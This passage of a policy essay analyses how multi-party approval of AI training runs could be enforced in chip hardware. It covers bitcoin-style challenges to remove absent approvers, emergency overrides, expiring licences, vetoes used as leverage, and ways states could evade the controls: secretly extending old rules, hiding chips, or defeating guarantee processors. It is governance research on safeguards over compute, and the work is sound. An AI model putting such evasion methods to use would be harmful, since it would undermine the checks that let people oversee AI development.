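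In their example, three people own 5,000 bitcoins. The wallet will release the money if all three sign, or if the enclave signs. Each bitcoin transaction spends particular outputs of earlier transactions, and each output can be spent only once. Suppose the second owner believes that the first has disappeared:

1. **Accusation.** The second owner asks the enclave to remove the first. The enclave immediately signs two transactions and hands over both.
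2. **Challenge.** The first transaction creates a tiny output worth 0.00001 bitcoin, called a life signal. The accused owner can spend it at any time. The enclave's signature can spend it only after Bitcoin has added 144 more blocks of transactions, which takes about 24 hours.
3. **Sign of life.** If the accused owner is present, she spends the life signal with her own key. This cancels her removal.
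4. **Removal.** The second transaction spends both the life signal and the 5,000 bitcoins, and moves the money to a wallet that needs only the other two owners' signatures, or the enclave's. If the life signal is still unspent after the waiting period, Bitcoin accepts this transaction. If the accused owner has spent it, the second transaction is permanently invalid.

The Bitcoin network, rather than the enclave, measures the waiting period and checks whether somebody has spent the life signal. The enclave has no reliable clock, and its host could show it a false copy of the blockchain, so a design that relied on it to detect an absence would be easy to fool.

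The accusers can't shorten the wait by hiding the first transaction, because the 144 blocks are counted from when it appears on the blockchain. If they publish it on a private copy, the removal is valid only on that copy, and they would have to extend the private copy faster than all of Bitcoin's other miners extend the public one. They also can't reuse an old challenge that the owner missed, because the enclave generates a new key for each accusation.

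Zhang and colleagues tried both outcomes on Bitcoin's test network. A falsely accused owner who replied in time kept her share of control, while an owner who did not reply lost hers after the waiting period. Preparing an accusation in a simulated group of 100 took about 10 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a 156-line version for Ethereum, which needs no enclave because programs on that blockchain can track members and deadlines.

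These trials show that the mechanism works as designed, but its safety depends on several assumptions. The accused must be able to reach the blockchain before the deadline. The enclave must keep its key secret, although researchers have extracted secrets from such enclaves, for example by observing their timing. In the basic design, a thief with the enclave's key could take all the money. The owners could reduce this risk by using a 3-of-4 wallet in which the enclave holds only the fourth key and releases it after a valid proof. A thief who stole that key would still need the help of two owners.

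The formal model also assumes that anyone who disappears never returns. That is reasonable for a lost key but not for a regulator that closes for two weeks, so a one-day challenge would remove far too many approvers. The waiting period would have to be longer than any absence the group is willing to excuse.

A sign of life proves only that somebody can use the key. A thief who has D's key can answer every challenge and keep D on the list. If D has lost its key, it will be removed even though its staff are still working. But an approver that quietly opposes a run can answer the challenge and keep its veto, which it would lose under a simple timeout.

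Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to companies that hold keys for customers. Such a company can clear itself only by showing that the customer's login was invalid, so refusing a valid request counts as being absent. That condition would be dangerous here, since no program can decide whether a regulator's objection to a training run is valid. A weaker condition might be useful. The approvers could require a signed yes or no within the challenge period, so that D could still refuse but would have to do so openly.

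The case for lowering the threshold is also stronger for money than for training runs. If one owner's key is gone, 5,000 bitcoins are lost forever, so the remaining owners may reasonably prefer to risk two of them stealing the money, whereas a blocked training run can wait. The scheme can also keep removing members until one person has sole control, as it does in the three-owner example. For training runs, the designer would have to set a minimum number of signatures that removals could not reduce.

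Adapting the method to AI chips would take more work. Bitcoin enforces the removal because the bitcoins exist only on its blockchain. A chip in A's building can't verify that A is showing it the latest public record, so a trusted body would have to check that record and sign the new list of approvers. That body's key would need as much protection as a quorum's.

### Emergency overrides and nuclear weapons

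An emergency override lets one person or a small group act without the normal approvers. A government might want one in case a rival state seems about to overtake it and there is no time to wait for D and E. If a single party with a 2% chance of being compromised held the override, the chance of a false approval would be at least 2%, about 260 times that of the plain 3-of-5 rule.

Sastry and colleagues cite the locks on nuclear weapons as a precedent for the start switch. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent a weapon from being armed without a code from higher command. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, partly to keep control of American weapons stationed with its allies in Europe. They raise the same problem of absent approvers, because a president who has to approve every use might be dead or unreachable when the order is needed.

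Nuclear planners call this the "always/never" problem. The weapons must always work when somebody with authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Zhang and colleagues apply the same phrase to cryptographic keys. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if they could not reach him in time. The commanders would have judged for themselves whether he was out of reach. These instructions stayed secret for decades, while the public rule was that only the president could decide.

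This precedent supports an override for training runs less than it might seem. An enemy who killed the president or cut the lines to Washington would want American weapons to stay unused. Advance delegation makes such an attack less attractive, because the commanders can still respond. With a start switch, A is the party most likely to benefit from silencing D, and an override would reward A by letting the run start without D's approval.

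The consequences of failing to act also differ. A nuclear force that can't respond may invite an attack, whereas a 14-day delay to A's run costs about $44 million in chip rent at $3.26 per chip-hour. A government that believed it was in a race might consider the delay much more harmful than that. But if it could declare the emergency itself, the other approvers' consent would matter only when the government chose to ask for it.

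### The joint safety board at OpenAI and Microsoft

Without enforcement, one party may not need an override. OpenAI and Microsoft created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review advanced models before release. Microsoft (2023) dates the board's procedures to 2021 and describes them as a comprehensive review of safety and alignment. It says the companies had used them for several models, including GPT-4.

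Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told reporters that the safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. His example was a new version of Bing that Microsoft began quietly testing in India in 2022, according to the NZ Herald. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that he was reporting what some employees believed, and that Microsoft denied releasing the model without proper testing.

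Later accounts support the central claim. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, who relied on insiders. In that account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. He had also told them that the joint board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. According to NeuronFeed, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, also testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the Indian deployment went ahead before the board's evaluation. She thought the model itself posed little risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones.

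None of these accounts describes the board as absent or slow to respond. Microsoft already had the model and was technically able to run it on its own servers without the board's consent. A release gate with an encrypted model would have prevented this if Microsoft had lacked the decryption key. Signed approvals would also have let the directors check how many enhancements the board had accepted, without relying on Altman's account.

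The case can also support a formal fallback. If A's chips won't start and D may never return, A's government might press the manufacturer to issue firmware that no longer requires the approvers' signatures. A published fallback with a long delay might reduce that pressure. The group could agree on it in advance, as ICANN's board did with its emergency options in 2020.

### Limiting the damage

A fallback is less dangerous if the absent approver has plenty of time to cancel it. When somebody triggers it, the group could post a notice in a public log and inform each silent approver through several separate channels, such as a phone call, a visit to its office and a message to its government. Any silent approver could then cancel the fallback with a signed reply. D could keep a second key for signing cancellations, stored apart from its main one. If the second key could only refuse requests,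 a thief could use it to delay a run but not to start one.

A longer delay can greatly reduce the risk that the fallback adds. Suppose an attacker has cut off C, D and E, but each day at least one of them has a 20% chance of getting a refusal out. The chance that all three stay silent for 14 days is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. The 2-of-5 fallback then makes a false approval about three times as likely as under the plain rule, instead of fifty times. After 30 days the chance that all three are still silent is 0.12%, and the fallback adds only about 6% to the original risk. A longer delay doesn't help in this way if a government has ordered its approvers to stay silent, because their chance of replying may be close to zero every day.

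Adding a substitute approver avoids lowering the threshold. Suppose a sixth party, F, may sign once a request has waited 14 days, and the original five can still sign. The next table assumes the worst case, in which the attacker can make F eligible to sign whenever it likes.

| Fallback from the 3-of-5 rule | Chance of a false approval | Compared with no fallback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
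| F may also sign, three signatures still needed | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 times |
| Any two of the five may approve | 3.8 × 10⁻³ | 50 times |
| One named party may approve alone | 2.0 × 10⁻² | 260 times |

If F takes over D's vote and the chips stop accepting D's signature, the risk doesn't rise, provided F is as hard to compromise as D and as independent of the others. D's side would therefore have to choose F, and F would have to respect any refusal from D.

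The designer can also restrict what the fallback can approve. Two signatures might be enough to extend a run to its next evaluation point if three approvers had already accepted the run, but not to start a new run, release a model or change the list of approvers. In the earlier example the evaluation points are 10²⁵ FLOP apart, so one use of the fallback would allow at most a tenth of A's run. The chips would have to count these uses, because ten in a row would add up to the whole run.

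These restrictions work better together. An attacker would have little use for a fallback that takes 30 days, requires public notice, can be cancelled by any silent approver and covers only part of an existing run. But that fallback would also do little to help A if D lost its key the day before a new run. The group would then need a substitute approver or a replacement key, and the run would have to wait until one was ready.

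### Different rules for starting and pausing

If a start request fails closed, A loses time and money, but no new model is trained. A failed pause request lets a run that somebody considers dangerous continue. The approvers therefore have good reason to require fewer signatures to pause a run than to start one.

A may not want to stop its own run, so suppose only the other four approvers count and each is absent 5% of the time. If a pause takes three signatures, enough of them will be present 98.6% of the time. If it takes two, the figure is 99.95%, and if it takes one, 99.999%. Lower thresholds also make it easier to stop the run for no good reason. If each approver has a 2% chance of being compromised, an attacker has a 7.8% chance of being able to forge a pause order when one signature is enough, and a 0.23% chance when it takes two.

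A false pause costs $3.1 million a day in idle chips and loses any work done since A last saved the model. Failing to pause could do far more harm, so a designer might accept pauses that need only one signature, despite the higher risk of forgery. But D may regulate A's foreign rivals, and it could use these pauses to slow A down.

How long a pause lasts matters as much as who can order it. If one approver can stop a run and three must sign before it resumes, the power to pause becomes a veto, and the run stays stopped if the others then disappear. Instead, the pause could end after seven days unless three approvers extend it, and each approver could order only one pause per run. If B, C, D and E each used theirs in turn, they could stop A for 28 days, at a cost of about $88 million. They would also have those four weeks to collect the three signatures needed for a longer pause.

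The order still has to take effect in A's data centre, where A's administrators could override the scheduler or disconnect the machines. The approvers would therefore have to rely on operating licences, which their servers could stop renewing as soon as a valid pause order appears. The chips would then stop when their current licences ran out, which could take up to a week if the licences are weekly.

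Pausing a model already in use calls for more care than pausing a training run, because a hospital or a power company may depend on the model and a sudden stop could do harm. The rules might therefore let two approvers immediately block new customers or disable a particular function, but require three to shut the model down completely.

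## Expiring licences and the power to withhold consent

The approvers of A's run can stop it by not renewing its weekly licences. If every AI chip in several countries depended on permission from the same few governments, any government whose signature was essential could stop them all by not signing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), the two researchers behind the guarantee processor described earlier, analyse this problem in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The appendix appears to be the fullest published design with states as approvers.

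### Rules that run out

In this design, states don't approve each training run. They approve the rules that the guarantee processors enforce, such as a ban on training above a certain amount of computing unless the model passes safety checks. Developers may do anything the rules allow. The basic version works as follows:

- All approvers must sign every rule change. The approvers are major states or groups of states, and the chip receives their public keys during assembly.
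- Each version of the rules has a limited lifetime, for example three months. If the owner hasn't installed a new version by then, the chip locks down.
- A smaller group, such as a majority of the approvers, can extend the lifetime of the current version.

Changing the rules therefore takes an n-of-n quorum, while keeping them in force takes only k of n.

Without an expiry date, owners could ignore a stricter version and keep the old one; with one, they can do so only until the old version expires. A's run takes 13 weeks, so if the approvers signed stricter rules just after A installed a three-month version, A could finish the whole run under the old rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that early versions might last only a month, so that owners soon have to install bug fixes. A could then complete only about a third of its run under the old rules, but the approvers would have to agree on a renewal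 twelve times a year instead of four.

Petrie and Aarne describe a variant that separates permission to operate from the rules. The chip needs a regular operating licence, which names the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use. The approvers can renew the licence without renegotiating the rules. The chip measures the licence period with a secure clock or by counting its own clock cycles. If it counts cycles, an owner could leave chips idle and save the permitted time for later, so the approvers might also need usage reports.

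### A failed renewal with three blocs

Suppose the approvers are three blocs, X, Y and Z. Version 7 of the rules expires on 31 March. X and Y want a stricter version 8, but Z won't sign it, so version 8 fails. What happens on 1 April depends on how many signatures it takes to extend version 7.

If one signature is enough, X can extend version 7 alone and the chips keep running. Z can do the same every three months, so it can keep the old rules in force indefinitely.

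If extending version 7 takes two approvals, X and Y can extend it without an answer from Z. But if Y sides with Z, X can't keep its own chips running.

If renewing a licence requires all three signatures, Z's refusal stops every governed chip in all three blocs, both those in training clusters and those that hospitals rely on. The same happens if Z would have signed but has lost its key.

The table uses the same illustrative chances of absence (5%) and compromise (2%) as before.

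| Signatures needed to extend | Who can stop every chip by not signing | Who can extend the old rules in secret | Chance that too few blocs are present | Chance that an attacker can forge an extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | All three together | Any one | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Two | Any two | Any two | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Three | Any one | Only all three together | 14.3% | 0.0008% |

The figures for absence are probably too high, because everyone knows the expiry date months ahead and a bloc can sign early. But they exclude deliberate refusals, and a government in a dispute has good reason to delay its signature until just before the deadline, when the others need it most.

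### Holding the chips hostage

Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver could use the threat of a lockdown to extract excessive concessions. How much it could demand would depend on what each side stood to lose. Suppose X has 100 clusters the size of A's and Z has five. At $3.26 per chip-hour, a day's lockdown costs X about $310 million and Z about $16 million, so Z can wait longer. Z might demand things unrelated to AI safety, such as lower tariffs or access to X's models.

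If two signatures are enough for an extension, Z can't do this without Y, but Aarne and Petrie point out that two of the three blocs could still jointly make demands of the third. A one-signature rule almost removes the threat. They suggest a similar rule for operating licences that governments could use to disable particular users' chips. A licence from any one of several major states would be valid, so a user could be shut down only if all of those states agreed.

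### A state that has defeated its own chips' restrictions

A lockdown is most dangerous if it doesn't affect everyone. Suppose Z finds a flaw in January that lets it disable the guarantee processors in its own data centres. Its chips are no longer bound by the rules or the expiry date. X and Y find out in March and propose looser rules to keep up, but Z refuses to sign.

If all three blocs must sign an extension, X's and Y's chips stop on 1 April while Z's continue. If two signatures are enough, X and Y can keep their chips running, but they can't exceed the limits of version 7 to compete, because Z can still veto any change. They could start making chips without guarantee processors, but replacing their existing chips would take time.

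Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to ask when breaking an agreement would pay. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and give both losing the race and a catastrophe a value of 0. Let v be the value of winning, p the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement pays if

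v × (1 − p) × q > 1.

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Breaking the agreement is then better than cooperating only if the chance of winning is above 74%. If the flaw alone gives Z a 65% chance of winning, the expected value of cheating is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.88, compared with 1 for cooperating, so Z does better by cooperating. If Z can also shut down its rival's chips, and this raises its chance to 80%, the value rises to 1.08 and Z does better by cheating. The extension rule could therefore determine whether Z keeps to the agreement.

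The result depends on the assumed values. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, cheating is the better choice whenever the chance of success is above 56%, so Z would cheat in both cases. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe such as nuclear war. Treating the two as equally bad makes the agreement look somewhat more stable than it would be.

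They conclude that states would probably find it safer to verify each other's conduct than to have chips enforce common rules, because if one side broke a verification agreement, the other could respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. They add that the mere possibility of a one-sided failure could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states.

### Secretly extending the old rules

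A bloc can also cheat when everyone has signed. Suppose X, Y and Z respond to new evidence of danger by approving a stricter version 8, to take effect on 1 April. X then also signs an extension of version 7 and loads it onto 40,000 chips in one of its data centres. If one signature is enough, the chips accept the extension because they cannot detect that version 8 exists. X can then train under the old limits while Y and Z keep to the new ones.

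Requiring more signatures for an extension needs no new technology and makes a secret extension harder, but it also lets fewer approvers hold the chips hostage by refusing to sign. With seven approvers and a majority rule, either abuse would take four of them, but all seven would have to sign every rule change. Aarne and Petrie expect a larger group to be slower and to accept more risk, because even the least worried approver must agree to any new restriction.

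Attestation would let Y and Z check which version X's chips are running. Once a chip has installed version 8, rollback protection stops it from returning to version 7. But X could claim that some chips were lost in transit when they are in a secret data centre. If X has a million governed chips and reports 4% missing, those 40,000 are enough for a run like A's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could rebuild confidence by verifiably refusing operating licences to missing chips. X could also install version 8 late and, for a few weeks, be the only bloc able to break the new rules.

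A third remedy is a signing device that will not sign conflicting documents. Each approver would keep its private key inside a guarantee processor, which would number or date each signature and record what it had signed. After signing version 8 for 1 April, X's device would not sign an extension of version 7 past that date. If X signed the extension first, the device would not sign version 8, and Y and Z would notice the missing signature.

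Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this device to further research. Backups are a difficulty because a second device with the same key could have a separate record, so X could sign version 8 on one device and the extension on the other. If the blocs ban copies, a broken device means a lost key, the kind of loss that ended the IACR's election. If X can defeat the guarantee processors in its own data centres, it might also be able to tamper with its signing device.

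For three blocs, a two-signature extension combined with attestation looks like the best compromise. If one bloc is absent, the other two can keep the chips running, and a dishonest bloc can't extend the old rules alone. This arrangement offers little protection if two of the blocs are close allies.

### A baseline instead of a lockdown

When a version expires, the chip could revert to a permanent set of restrictive rules instead of locking down. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights, because no later rule could take away the uses it permits. For example, a chip might always be allowed to run any computation in a small cluster with a slow outside connection, and to run certain approved workloads, such as a model that the authorities have confirmed is safe. In the failed renewal, A's 40,000-chip run would stop on 1 April, but a hospital could keep using an approved model.

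Z would then have much less leverage, and Aarne and Petrie think a generous enough baseline could make extensions unnecessary. Such a baseline could also persuade some states to accept rules that a majority can change, since they could fall back on it if they disliked the changes. Major powers would probably still reject an arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

The right level for the baseline is hard to choose. Petrie and Aarne explain that a generous baseline leaves less for the approvers to govern, while a very strict one is almost the same as none. Because the baseline is permanent, nobody can repair a security flaw in it unless the chips' owners cooperate. Suppose the baseline always allows clusters of 1,000 chips. If a flaw in the size check lets 40 such clusters work together, their owner can train on 40,000 chips for as long as the hardware lasts.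 Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology.

Another way to avoid lockdowns is a ratchet, under which rules can become looser but never stricter. The first version could ban all workloads above a moderate size, and the approvers could add exceptions as they learned which larger workloads were safe. Versions would not expire, so if Z disappeared, the approvers could not add new exceptions, but the chips would keep running under the existing limits. The drawback is that the approvers could not add restrictions if they discovered a new danger, or if more efficient training methods made runs below the original limit dangerous.

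### Unanimity or a supermajority

Under a supermajority rule, one missing or unwilling approver need not block every change. Suppose X and Y have four votes each, Z has two, and a rule change takes seven of the ten votes. X and Y can pass a change without Z, but neither can pass one without the other. Blocking a change takes four votes. (Aarne and Petrie's formula, n − k, gives three, but three votes against would still leave the seven needed.)

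Z would have good reason to object. X and Y could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly in Z, or threaten to do so unless Z shares its technology. Chips could in principle reject any rule that disadvantages a particular state, but nobody knows how to write that condition precisely enough for a computer. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect every major state to demand enough votes to block changes alone. If Z succeeds, the supermajority rule is in effect a unanimity rule. Such a system could cope with the absence of a minor approver, but not with the harder problem of a major power's absence.

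Some states might still prefer a rule without individual vetoes, because the rest of the group could then restrain a state that was becoming too powerful. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept such a rule if they were uncertain enough about which of them would be restrained.

### The dispute over vetoes

Sastry and colleagues worried that a veto over training would give its holder too much power. Aarne and Petrie note that some people may welcome that power, because AI development could then continue only with the consent of every major stakeholder. That might be justified for a technology that could threaten humanity's existence. A bloc could also use its veto to win a fairer share of the benefits or stricter safety measures.

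They think vetoes would be most practical if research chips were separate from the chips that run finished models. The latter could operate under a baseline that prevents their use for research. A veto would then stop new models without interrupting existing services.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt training above a set amount of computing. One option is hardware that allows remote or automatic shutdown of large clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues would consider a halt to frontier training a success, but they tie it to a measurable threshold that a panel of experts could regularly revise. A state with a veto needs no such justification, so Z could block a run because the run is dangerous or because Z is behind and wants time to catch up.

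Supporters and critics of vetoes may also have different systems in mind. If the rules expire and every bloc must agree to renew them, the most cautious bloc can stop everyone. If one signature can extend the rules indefinitely, the least cautious bloc can prevent any tightening. Anyone who wants vetoes for safety should therefore ask what the chips will do if the blocs fail to agree. A designer could give each bloc a veto over new frontier runs but let any two renew permission for everything else. Z could then hold up A's next run without shutting down the models that A's customers already use.

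### The Soviet absence of 1950

The United Nations Security Council has had to decide how to treat the absence of a member with a veto. In 1950 it had eleven members, five of them permanent: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Article 27 of the UN Charter required seven votes for any substantive decision, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this meant that no such decision could pass without a Soviet vote in favour.

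In January 1950 the Soviet delegate walked out of the UN Security Council because it would not remove the Nationalist government, by then based in Taiwan, from China's seat. He was still away when North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. Two days later the Council recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack. The resolution received seven votes in favour, the minimum it needed. Yugoslavia voted against, Egypt and India did not take part in the vote, and the Soviet Union was absent.

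The Soviet government called the decision illegal, both because a permanent member was absent and because the wrong government held China's seat. The other members relied on a practice dating from 1946 that let a permanent member abstain without blocking a decision, and they treated absence the same way. In 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted the practice on abstentions, but the case did not concern an absent member.

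The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August and could use the veto again. In November the UN General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets it recommend collective action when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting. This gave the UN a fallback when a veto-holder was present and blocked action, though the Assembly could only make recommendations.

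After the Soviet boycott had begun, the Council's members could still agree on what Article 27 meant, but a chip's designers would have to choose a rule before anyone was absent. A chip that required five signatures would have blocked the decision, while one that counted only signed refusals as vetoes would have let it through.

The Council's reading was reasonable partly because the Soviet Union had chosen to leave, knew that the Council was still meeting, and could return at any time. Possibly none of this is true of an approver whose connection has failed or whose key is lost. A long delay in June 1950 could also have meant the fall of South Korea, whereas a delay to a training run usually wastes money and time. The precedent is more useful for renewing existing permissions, where a lockdown could do harm, than for starting new runs. If the three blocs followed it for renewals, Z could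 stop the chips only by refusing openly.

### What the United States and China have accepted

All of these designs depend on rival governments letting one another control their chips. Even the proponents treat this as a last resort. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several states' approval for large training runs only if other measures fail to ease a dangerous rivalry.

Researchers have made some progress on the less demanding task of verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how each country could turn its AI safety commitments into claims the other can check, using three approaches based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and work with governments and companies. Even if this work succeeded,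 each country would know more about the other's training runs but would still have no power to stop them.

The governments have taken a more limited step. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the article, says the channel's value depends on how the two sides define an incident and "who sits at each end". A working channel could help an approver's counterparts find out why it had stopped answering, but they would still have to decide what to do if the approver never replied.

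*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful because approvers would need shared tests to judge the same evidence. But each government would still decide for itself what to do with the results.

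Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before their talks, Trump told other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Rule changes that need a foreign government's signature would almost certainly count as such regulation. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. He didn't mention joint control of chips or training in the reported remarks.

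Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes Xinhua, China's state news agency, but only as saying that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. If the two governments describe a general principle differently, they would probably find it much harder to agree on rules precise enough for a chip to enforce.

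Access to chips could give some states a reason to accept oversight. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. But the United States is home to the leading chip designers, so the agreement gives it little reason to let a foreign government veto American runs. Recent American policy also makes trading chip access for oversight less likely. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the restriction, according to Global Times.

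China would also have to trust that the chips contained no hidden American controls. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every chip, and that the chip would lock down if the two processors disagreed. This would guard against a backdoor, but a fault in either bloc's processor could stop the chip.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI gives him more freedom to approve talks. In Aarne and Petrie's model, however, a large lead makes a binding agreement less attractive. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation, a state with an 80% chance of winning would stay out if it put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, but would join if it put the risk at 20%. Evidence of greater danger might therefore change the American position even if the lead stayed the same. Chan considers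 an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
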